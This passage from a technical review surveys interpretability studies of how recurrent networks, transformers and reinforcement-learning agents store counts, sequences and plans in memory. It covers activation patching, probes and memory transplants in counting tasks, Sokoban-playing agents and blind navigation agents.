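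The study also tested individual neurons in an LSTM with only 20 hidden units, where the activity of two neurons closely followed the count. Copying both from donor to recipient produced the right behaviour in 40 per cent of trials, and the errors followed no pattern, such as stopping one token early. Exchanging one direction found by a linear map in an LSTM of the same size succeeded in 83 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers picked the neurons by their correlation with the count but trained the map on the interventions themselves. Even so, the two neurons evidently hold only part of the count, and the network still uses the rest from other neurons.

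The exchanges worked less well when the counts were large or far apart, so the variable is less exact than an integer in a computer program. The training data contained more small counts than large ones, which may partly explain this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in transformed coordinates, so DAS too can leave a network in a state it never reaches on its own.

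### Transformers that count again at every step

A recurrent network has to keep its count in its state, but a transformer can look back at every token. To test whether a two-layer transformer also keeps a running total, the researchers replaced the whole vector at the newest position, after the first layer, with the vector from a donor sequence. This also changes the keys and values that later steps read in the second layer. If the vector contains everything the network needs to continue, the later output should follow the donor sequence. If the output still follows the original sequence, the network must be getting the count from somewhere else.

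GRUs and LSTMs pass this test by design, but the transformers failed it. In 96.4 per cent of trials, their output was exactly what it would have been without the replacement. The figure was 94.9 per cent for a second set of transformers, which had trained on sequences with meaningless filler tokens so that a token's position no longer gave away the count. DAS also did poorly at finding a count in the transformers' states, with an accuracy of at most 0.13.

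The researchers could, however, change how much a single token contributed to the total. Suppose the recipient has read three demonstration tokens and written two responses, so it has one left to write. If the researchers replace the newest token's −1 with the +1 of a demonstration token, the sum rises from 1 to 3, and the network should write three more. The results of these swaps matched the context-summing program in 80 per cent of trials, and in 93.5 per cent with the transformers trained on filler tokens. The lower figure probably reflects some reliance on position. In a one-layer transformer with no position information, the researchers added an extra token's contribution directly to the attention sum, and the stopping point moved as predicted every time.

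These transformers therefore resemble the parity machine that keeps a list. They recount from the context at every step, which also explains why replacing the newest vector had so little effect. The donor and recipient both had a response token at that position, so the replacement only swapped one −1 for another.

To show that shallow transformers must work this way, the study also proves that they cannot compute each position's total from the total at the position before. That way, information would advance only one position per layer, so a total after t steps would need at least t layers. The proof does not exclude a network that adds up all the earlier tokens in a single layer of attention and stores the sum at the newest position for later steps to read. The replacement experiment does exclude this, at least for the transformers it covered.

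Larger models may behave differently. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave open-weight language models long strings of identical items to count. They replaced the internal vectors of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a donor string, from an early layer upwards, without changing the text. The models then read further items that the researchers had held out from their tuning. The final answer continued exactly from the donor's count in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Replacements from a donor with the same count changed nothing, so editing alone did not shift the answers.

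In some cases, then, these models do carry a total forward, but they spread it over several recent items, so a test that replaced only the newest vector could miss it. Dai and Fan also found a direction at the final token from which a linear probe could read the count, but setting it to other values left the answer unchanged in almost every case they tried.

### Storing a sequence by scale

DAS assumes that different variables occupy different directions in the state. In the counting study, wider GRUs fitted this assumption better than narrow ones. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which the assumption fails almost completely for narrow GRUs.

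Their GRUs read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and repeat them in order. While repeating, the network reads each symbol it writes as its next input. All the networks learned the task. The smallest, with a state of 48 numbers, repeated 95 per cent of sequences without an error. Giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would take nearly 300 directions, but a state of 48 or 64 numbers has room for only 48 or 64 directions at right angles to each other.

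The small networks use size instead. A GRU updates its state by

h(t) = (1 − z)·h(t−1) + z·u

where u is the new content and the gate z takes values between 0 and 1. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually over the course of the sequence, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network recovers the symbols by peeling off one layer at a time.

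Their toy model shrinks each new symbol to 0.4 times the scale of the last. With two invented symbol vectors, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), the sequence A, B, A gives

1·(1, 0) + 0.4·(0, 1) + 0.16·(1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The first coordinate is larger, so the network writes A. It reads that A back as input and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.16, 0.4). Now the second coordinate is larger, so it writes B and subtracts (0, 0.4), which leaves (0.16, 0), the final A. The factor has to be below 0.5, because otherwise the later symbols could add up to more than the one the network should write next.

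A linear patch can't change only the first A in this memory. The two As lie along the same direction, and the value 1.16 combines them, so copying that coordinate from a donor replaces both. Rotating the space doesn't separate them either. But an edit at the right scale can change one position alone. To replace the symbol at position j, Csordás and colleagues add the scaled difference between the new and old symbols' vectors:

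h′ = h + s(j)·(e_new − e_old)

s(j) = g·γ^j + β·j + b

They learn the symbol vectors e and the scaling parameters g, γ, β and b, which can differ for each number in the state. In the toy example, changing B to A means adding 0.4·(A − B), which gives (1.56, 0), exactly the memory of A, A, A.

The researchers compared this edit with two versions of DAS. One searches for a separate set of coordinates for each position, and the other searches for one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The figures are the share of edits after which the GRU output the whole intended sequence.

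| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled difference | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The first row comes from a harder test, in which the researchers changed about half of the positions at once. The other two rows come from changing one symbol at a time, and the gap between them is just as wide in the smallest networks.

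The scaled edit also works in the largest networks, where linear patches succeed every time, so this doesn't prove that a network stores symbols by scale. The gates are better evidence of how the largest networks store them. In the largest GRU, individual gates shut abruptly at different times and freeze a different group of numbers for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaled edit can approximate this pattern well enough to work because the gates still close in order.

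*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar code in an LSTM trained on real English words, which it reads as a series of speech sounds and repeats. When the researchers tried to turn a real word into an invented one by changing one sound, the best linear patch succeeded 17 per cent of the time, the onion edit 63 per cent, and an edit that also rotated the sound's direction a little further at each position 72 per cent. For changes that restored a real word, the figures were 23, 90 and 93 per cent. The onion account was therefore incomplete for this network, the only one they studied. Success also depended on the word that the edit would create. The 72 per cent rose to 87 when the researchers left out targets with runs of three sounds that never occur in the training words, although the unedited network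 could repeat all the targets.

### When a patch fails

The small GRUs show why a failed linear patch is weak evidence that a variable is absent. After the input ends, the network repeats the sequence almost perfectly from its state vector alone, so the vector must contain all nine symbols. Yet linear patches changed the right symbol in at most 1 per cent of trials. With a state of 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1 per cent of the time and a small neural network 4 per cent, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time recovered it 97 per cent of the time.

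Trying more flexible maps until one works can make success meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm perfectly. In its experiments, non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80 per cent even in untrained networks with random weights.

The onion edit is less open to this objection. With 64 numbers in the state, it has 2,176 adjustable values, slightly more than the 2,016 in a rotation of the same space. Csordás and colleagues also arrived at its form by looking at the gates. When they fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, accuracy fell from 87 to 21 per cent. The onion edit also doesn't fit every small network. They trained other GRUs that could not read their own output while repeating, and so could not peel off the symbols one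 by one. On these networks, with 64 numbers in the state, the onion edit succeeded in only 41 per cent of trials, while the linear patch for neighbouring pairs succeeded in 95 per cent.

That last figure also shows that DAS can work in a network this small, so its failure on the original GRUs is evidence about how they store the sequence. Without such a check, a failed patch may be uninformative. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tried to transplant a count of repeated items between runs of text-to-speech models. In one model, Llasa-8B, a donor with the same count as the recipient shifted the output about as much as a donor with a different count (medians of 0.246 and 0.217). The transplant disrupted the model whatever count it carried, and the paper drew no causal conclusion from it.

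## A puzzle-solving agent whose plans can be rewritten

A network that repeats a sequence needs memory because the sequence is no longer available when the network has to write it out. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse seen from above, and the walls, boxes and targets stay visible throughout. The best move depends only on the present board, so Sokoban is not a history-dependent task by the matched-history definition. But finding that move can take more computation than an agent performs in one step. An agent with a memory can store a half-finished plan and continue it at the next step.

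Planning helps in this game because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

### An agent that stores unfinished computation

Guez and colleagues introduced an agent for such games, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden and cell vectors form a grid, so that each square of the board has its own set of numbers. The network updates these numbers mainly from the neighbouring squares. The agent is model-free, which means it learned from reward alone and has no built-in simulator for trying out moves.

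*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a DRC with three ConvLSTM layers. The network runs the whole stack three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Each layer keeps two vectors of 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the network carries 3 × 64 × 32 × 2 = 12,288 numbers from step to step. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels with four boxes.

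An agent can play well without any of this memory. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC and a ResNet, a convolutional network that keeps no memory between moves. The ResNet solved 97.9 per cent of ordinary test levels and the DRC 99.3 per cent. The gap was wider on medium-difficulty levels, where the ResNet solved 59.4 per cent and the DRC 76.6 per cent, even though the ResNet has more than twice as many weights.

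The DRC also performs better when it gets time to think. In a thinking step, researchers show the agent the same board again without carrying out its move. Six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent. Because the board stays the same during these steps, any change in the agent's first move must come from its memory.

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent occasionally walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, and giving the agent six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Most loops evidently help the agent by giving it extra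 time to think.

### What changing the board can show

In the T-maze, a researcher can change the cue and still present the same junction later. Sokoban has no such hidden cue. If a researcher blocks the agent's route with a wall, an agent with a stored plan has to revise it, but an agent with no memory will also go another way because it sees the wall. The wall changes both the present input and the correct move, so taking another route is weak evidence of a plan.

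Bush and colleagues added and removed walls in the middle of episodes. The agent found another route in all five examples with an added wall. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the agent took it in three of five examples and kept to its old plan in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent treats some plans as complete and stops looking for better ones. Ignoring the shortcut is a better sign of memory than avoiding the wall. To confirm that memory is the cause, a researcher could start the agent on the altered board with a blank memory and check that it takes the shortcut.

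More carefully designed levels can show how the computation develops over time. In one set, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target right away, the box blocks the corridor and the agent can never finish the level. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps when it was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

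We would expect this pattern if the agent builds a route square by square, starting from the far end. But a network that takes longer to register a distant box would show the same delay without representing any route in between. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers had to look inside the memory and then change it.

### Reading the plan from the grid

Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts at each square. The first is whether, and in which direction, the agent will step onto the square again. The second is whether, and in which direction, a box will be pushed off the square. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. A probe's only input is the 32 cell-vector numbers at one square in one layer, and it has just 160 adjustable weights.

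The second-layer probes had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions in which a box might leave a square. (A high F1 score means that a probe finds most of the true cases and gives few false positives.) Probes given only what the board showed at that square scored 0 for three of the directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped the memory probes only slightly, so the network seems to store each planned move at the square where it will happen.

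The agent does not seem to store its plan as a list of moves. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole cell vector. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only a little better than probes trained on the visible board. The plan is more like a map with arrows, and the agent follows the arrow at its current position.

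Over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, the decoded map predicted the agent's later actions steadily better in all three layers. The 2024 study found that the map also grew longer. While the agent walked in loops, the map gained 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching times in other episodes. In the ResNet, by contrast, the decoded plan improved from layer to layer but not from one move to the next.

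A higher score here means the map better matches the agent's eventual behaviour. The score could rise because the agent is settling on a plan, good or bad. The corridor levels suggest that the plan also improves. With no thinking time, the decoded map shows the agent pushing the first box onto the nearby target. Over the thinking steps, a path extends backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the entrance, the map changes and the agent pushes the first box out of the way.

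### Pushing the agent onto the longer route

To test whether the agent uses this map, Bush and colleagues wrote on it. A linear probe has one vector of 32 weights for each possible value, and they added the vector w for the value they wanted to the cell vector g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w

The researchers built 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares along the short route, and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

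The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over five separately trained probes. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
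| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. These levels offer only two routes, so almost anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent down the other. Their results also varied widely. For the agent's path in the third layer, the standard deviation was 37.9 points, larger than the average, so some random vectors must have worked often and others hardly ever. The third-layer result for box routes is therefore the most convincing, because random vectors almost always failed there. The first-layer result for boxes is much weaker.

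The researchers also repeated the edit, adding the "never" vectors at every step of the episode and the direction vector at every step until the agent or box had set off on the long route. The agent may therefore have treated the short route as blocked for as long as the edit lasted. The experiment shows that these numbers influence the agent's choice of route, but not whether the agent would have stored the new plan and followed it after the researchers stopped.

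Bush and colleagues' test on a ResNet makes this gap clearer. The same kind of edit to the ResNet's first layer, with vectors four times as strong, was very successful in both types of level. A ResNet carries nothing from one move to the next, so a repeated edit can steer an agent along a route even if the agent has no memory in which to keep a plan. But the edited DRC did show signs of planning around the change. After four steps, its decoded map included the rest of the long route, most of which the researchers had not written in.

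In another experiment, Bush and colleagues stopped the edit sooner. They built 200 corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. They marked either the agent's way into the corridor or a push that would move the first box aside, and repeated the edit at every tick until the agent moved that box. At suitable layers and strengths, the agent solved levels it had always failed. Mere disruption is a less likely explanation here, because the edit improved the agent's play. But once the box is out of the way, the agent can see the open corridor on the board, so it no longer needs to remember the plan to finish the level.

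### Edits on harder levels

In the current version of their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues object that Bush and colleagues' handmade levels were too simple, since most of them do not require long-term planning. They tested their own DRC on the hard levels of a standard collection. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value α. With p for the probe's weights, the edit is

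h′ = h + p·max(0, α − h·p) / |p|²

An edit therefore changes nothing if the score is already high enough. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

Requests to move a box in a different direction succeeded in 49.3 per cent of 24,000 trials. Many of the failed requests were for pushes that would have trapped the box, which the agent usually avoided. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box, and found that one did in 82.5 per cent of cases. This measure is generous because it allows three attempts. For requests to change the agent's own direction, the two figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

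This looks like the opposite of Bush and colleagues' result, in which the agent's path was easier to change than the box's. The difference probably comes from the levels. In the later paper, the researchers explain that the numbers for the agent's movement matter only while it is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues' path levels tested that situation, while a sample from hard levels also includes many pushes. The studies also differed in what they measured, which was a single move in one and a whole solution in the other.

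The 2024 study partly answers what happens when the editing stops. In one level with two equally good paths, editing the memory at the first step was enough to commit the agent to either path. In an almost empty level, the researchers imposed a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed it, but switched to a shorter route as soon as they stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues report that agents usually abandon an inferior plan this way, so many of Bush and colleagues' agents might also have returned to the short route if the editing had stopped.

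An agent that can see the whole board should correct a bad plan, so the correction doesn't show that the memory is unimportant. But it does limit what a single rewrite can achieve. In Sokoban, the visible board conflicts with an inferior plan at every step, whereas nothing at the junction of a T-maze conflicts with an edited cue.

### How the plan grows from both ends

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description of the map. The hidden vector of their DRC has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In many of these channels, a high value at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. They call the 59 channels that hold such routes "path channels", and a researcher can read the plan from them without training a probe.

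Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves further ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a short-term channel holds the earlier push while a long-term channel holds the later one. Once the first box has passed, the later push moves into its own short-term channel.

The network extends its plan with what the paper calls plan extension kernels, which are sets of weights that copy an arrow from one square to the next. Suppose a box is on square 1 of an empty row and its target is on square 6. The network first marks "push right" on square 1, because the box is there, and on square 5, because a push from there would put the box on the target. One set of kernels then extends the first mark forwards to square 2, and another extends the second mark backwards to square 4. The two chains meet at square 3. If square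 3 were a wall instead, the network would put a negative value there, and the same kernels would spread it back along the chain and erase the route. The kernels that start turns are weaker, so the plan tends to go straight until something is in the way.

When two routes compete for the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and only the stronger one stays active. In one level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the two channels left both routes active.

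The most direct evidence that this plan is stored in memory comes from a test that, unlike the repeated edits, specifically removes what the agent carries forward. The researchers cleared what a group of channels had accumulated and let the network refill them from the previous observation alone, so those channels could not carry a plan over several steps. Clearing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because clearing a random set of 37 path channels cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

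The paper also suggests that the cell vector, which Bush and colleagues edited, may not be the most effective part of the memory to change. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, replacing the cell vector with its average at the start of each step cut performance by about 21 per cent, whereas doing the same to the hidden vector left the agent unable to solve any level. Part of the second effect may come from using an artificial average, and the result may not apply to Bush and colleagues' network, which was trained separately.

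Editing the box path channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases, and editing the agent path channels did so in 53.2 per cent. The earlier best-case figures for probes were 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. The paper concludes from this that the probes had picked up channels that predict the plan without causing it. The difference is within the margin of error for boxes and much larger for the agent's own moves, although the probe figures come from the hard levels and may not be directly comparable. Editing the few channels that hold only the next move worked at least 98.9 per cent of the time, but these channels only pass the chosen move to the output.

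The researchers also tested the account of dead ends. They found moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength next to a square with a negative value, then made that value positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. In one large level they examined closely, the same edit led the network to plan a route through a wall.

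They could also predict how to repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the stored routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain these routes by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. This changes the rule for updating the memory but not its current contents. Four more DRCs, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels.

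### Whether the agent searches

Both groups agree that the agent stores its plan square by square, uses the plan to choose moves, and builds it forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They have disagreed about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues, relying largely on examples of decoded maps changing over time, describe a parallel search in which the agent evaluates possible routes by their consequences. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. The researchers had looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The thinking time a level needed also did not correlate well with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

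The later paper moves closer to Bush and colleagues, because it finds that the memory holds competing routes at the same time and that a mechanism chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues now liken the strength of a route to an estimate of its value. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues an objective through its own internal reasoning. Whether that label fits depends on how much evaluation it requires. The network rejects routes that run into walls, but it doesn't appear to compare the lengths of those that work. It normally finds the shorter route because a shorter chain takes fewer ticks to complete.

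Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, into the agent's memory before the first step. Each stopped two squares short of the target. The network completed both, then kept the longer one and discarded the shorter, because the longer one arrived with a stronger signal. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter route. The test used only one handmade level, but a single edit there was enough to make an inferior plan last. The edit succeeded where the imposed detour had failed, probably because the inferior plan was nearly complete and the network had no finished alternative to replace it.

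## Navigation agents given the memory of an earlier run

The Sokoban agent could rebuild a lost plan because it always saw the whole board, but a blind agent can't recover lost information this way. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, the agent receives the goal's position, its own position and its heading, all relative to where it started. It gets no image, and no signal when it hits a wall. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

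The agent is a three-layer LSTM whose hidden and cell vectors hold 3,072 numbers in all. In houses it had never visited, it reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes. The researchers also measured how direct its routes were, scoring each episode as

path efficiency = success × (length of shortest path / length of path taken)

where success is 1 or 0. The agent averaged 62.9 per cent. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, averaged 83.0. A hand-written program that walks straight at the goal and follows any wall it hits managed only 46, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at every wall.

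Since the agent always has its own location and the goal's, the information it needs from the past is mainly about obstacles. If it tries to move forward and its position barely changes, there is probably a wall. A linear probe on the memory detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and with 96 per cent accuracy when it used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers.

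### How far back the memory reaches

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much of the past the agent uses by limiting its memory to the latest k observations. At every step they reset the memory to zeros and rebuilt it from those observations alone, leaving the present observation unchanged. With k = 1 the agent almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, and the agent walks 89 metres on average in that many steps.

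The figure of 1,000 steps is less secure than it looks. To the network, a shortened history resembles an episode that began partway along the route, but an agent that really started there might have walked differently. Some of the loss at small k may therefore come from an unfamiliar history and not from missing information. When the researchers trained new agents with a fixed limit from the outset, these did better than the original agent cut to the same length. Even so, a limit of 256 steps, the longest they could afford to train, fell short of unlimited memory. (Longer limits also made training harder, which may have held these agents back.)

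Shortening the history shows roughly how old the useful information is, but not whether the agent has stored a layout of the rooms, a list of collisions or something else.

### A second agent that starts with the first one's memory

The researchers let one agent walk from a start S to a goal T, then placed a second agent at S with the first agent's final hidden and cell vectors as its starting memory. Neither agent had been in the house before, so the second agent's only advance information about it came from the copied memory. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first.

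Some of the 22 points do not come from the memory. The researchers dropped episodes in which the first agent never reached T, because there was no finished run to repeat. A failed episode scores 0, so leaving out the 5 per cent that failed would on its own raise the first agent's average to about 66. The second agent also had its own training, on routes that the first agent had completed, and it began each run facing the way the first agent had faced at the end.

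Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained two further sets of second agents as controls. One set started with a memory of zeros, and the other with the state of a randomly weighted LSTM that the researchers had moved along the trained agent's path. Both controls had the same dropped episodes, extra training and starting direction as the main experiment, and differed only in what the memory held. They performed about equally well, and the agents with the trained memory beat them by 13 points of path efficiency and 4 points of success. The 13-point gain is the fair estimate of how much the copied memory helped. Because the random LSTM's memory didn't help, the result also shows that passing the route through an arbitrary LSTM isn't enough, at least for second agents of this kind.

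Much of the gain came from leaving out detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62 per cent of the first agent's paths contained at least one loop that led nowhere, and these loops averaged 101 steps. Second agents given the trained memory skipped far more of these loops than the controls did. The copied memory worked equally well for second agents that had to walk back from T to S, which would be surprising if the memory held only an ordered list of moves.

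Wijmans and colleagues also conclude that the memory supports shortcuts through space the first agent never entered, but the evidence for this is weaker. On routes where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. An agent that cut a corner slightly would produce the 0.32-metre distance, which is little more than one forward step.

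A more basic limit on what the transplant can show is that the second agent, though it had the same design as the first, learned its own weights while receiving memories of this kind. It is in effect a very capable probe that outputs a route instead of a label. The researchers also trained a more conventional decoder to draw a floor plan from the final memory. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for plans drawn from the random network's memory.

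Like other probe results, these are good evidence that the memory contains information about the layout, but not that the first agent used it. For example, the first agent never had to make the return trip to S. Shortening the histories changed the first agent's own behaviour, so those results do bear on what it used, but they don't show which information that was. To connect the memory's content to the agent's behaviour, a researcher would have to give an altered memory to a policy not trained on transplants.

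In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied an agent in a dark room. It has to find a key it can't see from a distance, then the door, and it repeats this task many times without the layout changing. A short buffer holds the agent's most recent steps. Every 32 steps, the agent rewrites a summary of four vectors and empties the buffer, so only the summary carries the key's location forward. When the researchers cleared the summary, the agent lost its benefit. When they replaced it with a summary from a different room, without retraining, the agent's behaviour shifted towards the task in that other room. Losing information would not by itself cause this shift, so the policy must have been acting on the content of the other room's summary.

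### Memory that settles into a loop

When an agent repeats a task in the same surroundings, its memory can start to repeat too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in small mazes and video games in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. In the mazes, the agent sees only the nine squares around it. Each time it reaches the goal, the researchers return it to the start without resetting its memory, so it can use what it learned on earlier laps. After some exploration it settles on one route, and its recurrent state then passes through nearly the same sequence of values on every lap.

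Li and colleagues describe these loops as limit cycles. A limit cycle is a closed path through a system's possible states that the system returns to after a small push away from it. Here, the system is the agent and environment acting on each other.

To measure stability, the researchers ran two copies of the system from almost identical states and tracked the distance δ between them over K = 1,000 steps:

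λ = [log(δ₁/δ₀) + log(δ₂/δ₁) + … + log(δ_K/δ_(K−1))] / (K − 1)

The intermediate distances cancel, so λ depends only on the first and last. If the distance fell from 0.1 to 0.001, for example, λ would be log(0.01)/999, or about −0.005. λ is negative when the copies converge and positive when they drift apart. It was mostly negative for the trained policies in all three combinations of network, task and training method that the paper plots, and positive for networks with random weights.

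Li and colleagues also added random noise to the recurrent state of a settled agent. In most environments the state soon returned to its old loop, but in the games *Bossfight* and *Bigfish* it wandered for much longer. They attribute this to the moving enemies and fish, which keep the observations from repeating.

### Why recovery does not make memory unimportant

The agent could recover in these tests even if its route depended heavily on its memory, because the noise was small and random. In a state of 256 numbers, random noise has on average only 4 per cent of its squared length along any ten chosen directions. If the route depends on a few directions, most of the noise falls outside them.

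The environment also helps restore the agent's memory. A settled agent receives the same observations on every lap, and these push its memory back towards the values it had before the intervention. Fast recovery in a repetitive task is therefore weak evidence that an agent would recover in a T-maze, where it sees the cue only once.

Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one settled lap and played them to a GRU over and over, starting from 100,000 random memory states and ignoring the actions the network chose. After 1,000 steps, many of these runs had settled into stable loops, but not all into the same one. Most of the loops gave the wrong actions for the route, and the researchers call these "ghost orbits". So two copies of a network can receive identical observations for 1,000 steps and still act differently because they started with different memories.

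The paper's proof fits this result. It assumes a region of memory states in which every update brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed proportion, as long as they receive the same input. Inside such a region a repeating input leads to exactly one loop, and the network gradually forgets where in the region it began. Nothing in the proof rules out several regions with a loop in each. A small push then fades, while a push large enough to reach another region can have a permanent effect. (Many of the random starting states may be ones the agent would never reach by itself, so the ghost orbits show what the network can do more than what it normally does.)

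### Starting a new run with a settled memory

In the maze experiments, a GRU agent that starts with a memory of zeros most often needs about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on its route. When researchers started the agent with the memory state from an earlier run that had already settled into a loop, the most common time fell to about 50 steps. They left the network's weights unchanged, so it was not trained to use the transplanted state.

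As with other full transplants, this result was close to inevitable, because a settled agent begins every new lap at the start of the maze with its memory intact. The partial transplants are more informative. Li and colleagues had earlier ranked directions in the memory by how strongly they correlated with the agent's behaviour. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of variables in one dataset that vary together with combinations in another. One dataset held the recurrent states, and the other described the agent's path as a grid of values that decrease with distance from the route.

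They then randomised part of the settled state before injecting it. When they kept the top-ranked directions and filled the rest with noise, the agent still settled in about 50 steps. When they randomised only the top-ranked directions, it again took about 250 steps, as though it had received no memory. The first result makes it unlikely that noise alone caused the second. The two results are much better evidence than the correlations for the claim that the agent uses these directions to find its way.

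The paper also calls the remaining directions causally irrelevant to the task. This is too strong, because the agent keeps observing the maze after the injection and could restore the information in those directions within a few steps. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the particular maze. Some of it might come from a general switch from exploring to repeating a route, which any settled state could cause. Injecting a settled state from a different maze would distinguish the two, because only the switch would carry over.

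### Transplanting the state of a learning rule

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, did compare matching and mismatched donors, though for a different kind of memory. Reinforcement learning normally updates an agent's weights with a formula that people wrote. Disco103 is a learning rule that other researchers found by automated search. It contains a recurrent network whose 128-unit LSTM state carries over from one update of the agent's weights to the next. In the general equations, each step is now a weight update, the observation is the latest batch of experience, and the output is a change to the agent's weights. The LSTM state holds a history of the training so far, and Luo edited it while leaving the rule's own weights fixed.

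Most of the experiments used Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling object. Luo multiplied every reward by a constant between 0.001 and 1,000. This doesn't change which moves are best, but it can disrupt a learning rule that depends on rewards being a certain size. Scores run from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. The rule Luo tested reached at least 0.8 at every scale when it kept its state, but only at scales from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset the state to zero after each update. At the smallest scale, it scored 0.83 with its state intact and 0.00 with the resets.

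The benefit depended on the task. In a version of Catch with longer episodes, the usable range spanned a factor of 1,000 with the state and a factor of 100 without it. In a simplified version of the game *Breakout*, resetting the state didn't narrow the usable range.

Freezing the state had a smaller effect than erasing it. On a larger Catch board with ordinary rewards, the rule's final score was 0.97 when the state kept updating and 0.79 when it was held at zero. When Luo let the state develop for the first 400 of 20,000 updates and then froze it, the final score was 0.95. Most of the state's contribution therefore came from the first 2 per cent of training.

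For the transplants, Luo trained donors for 400 updates and copied only their recurrent state into new runs, each with an untrained agent. Some donors had learned with rewards of the same size as the recipient's, others with rewards at the opposite end of the range. Luo either let the copied state keep changing during the new run or restored it after every update. The scores below are for recipients with rewards multiplied by 0.001. An ordinary run in the same experiment scored 0.68.

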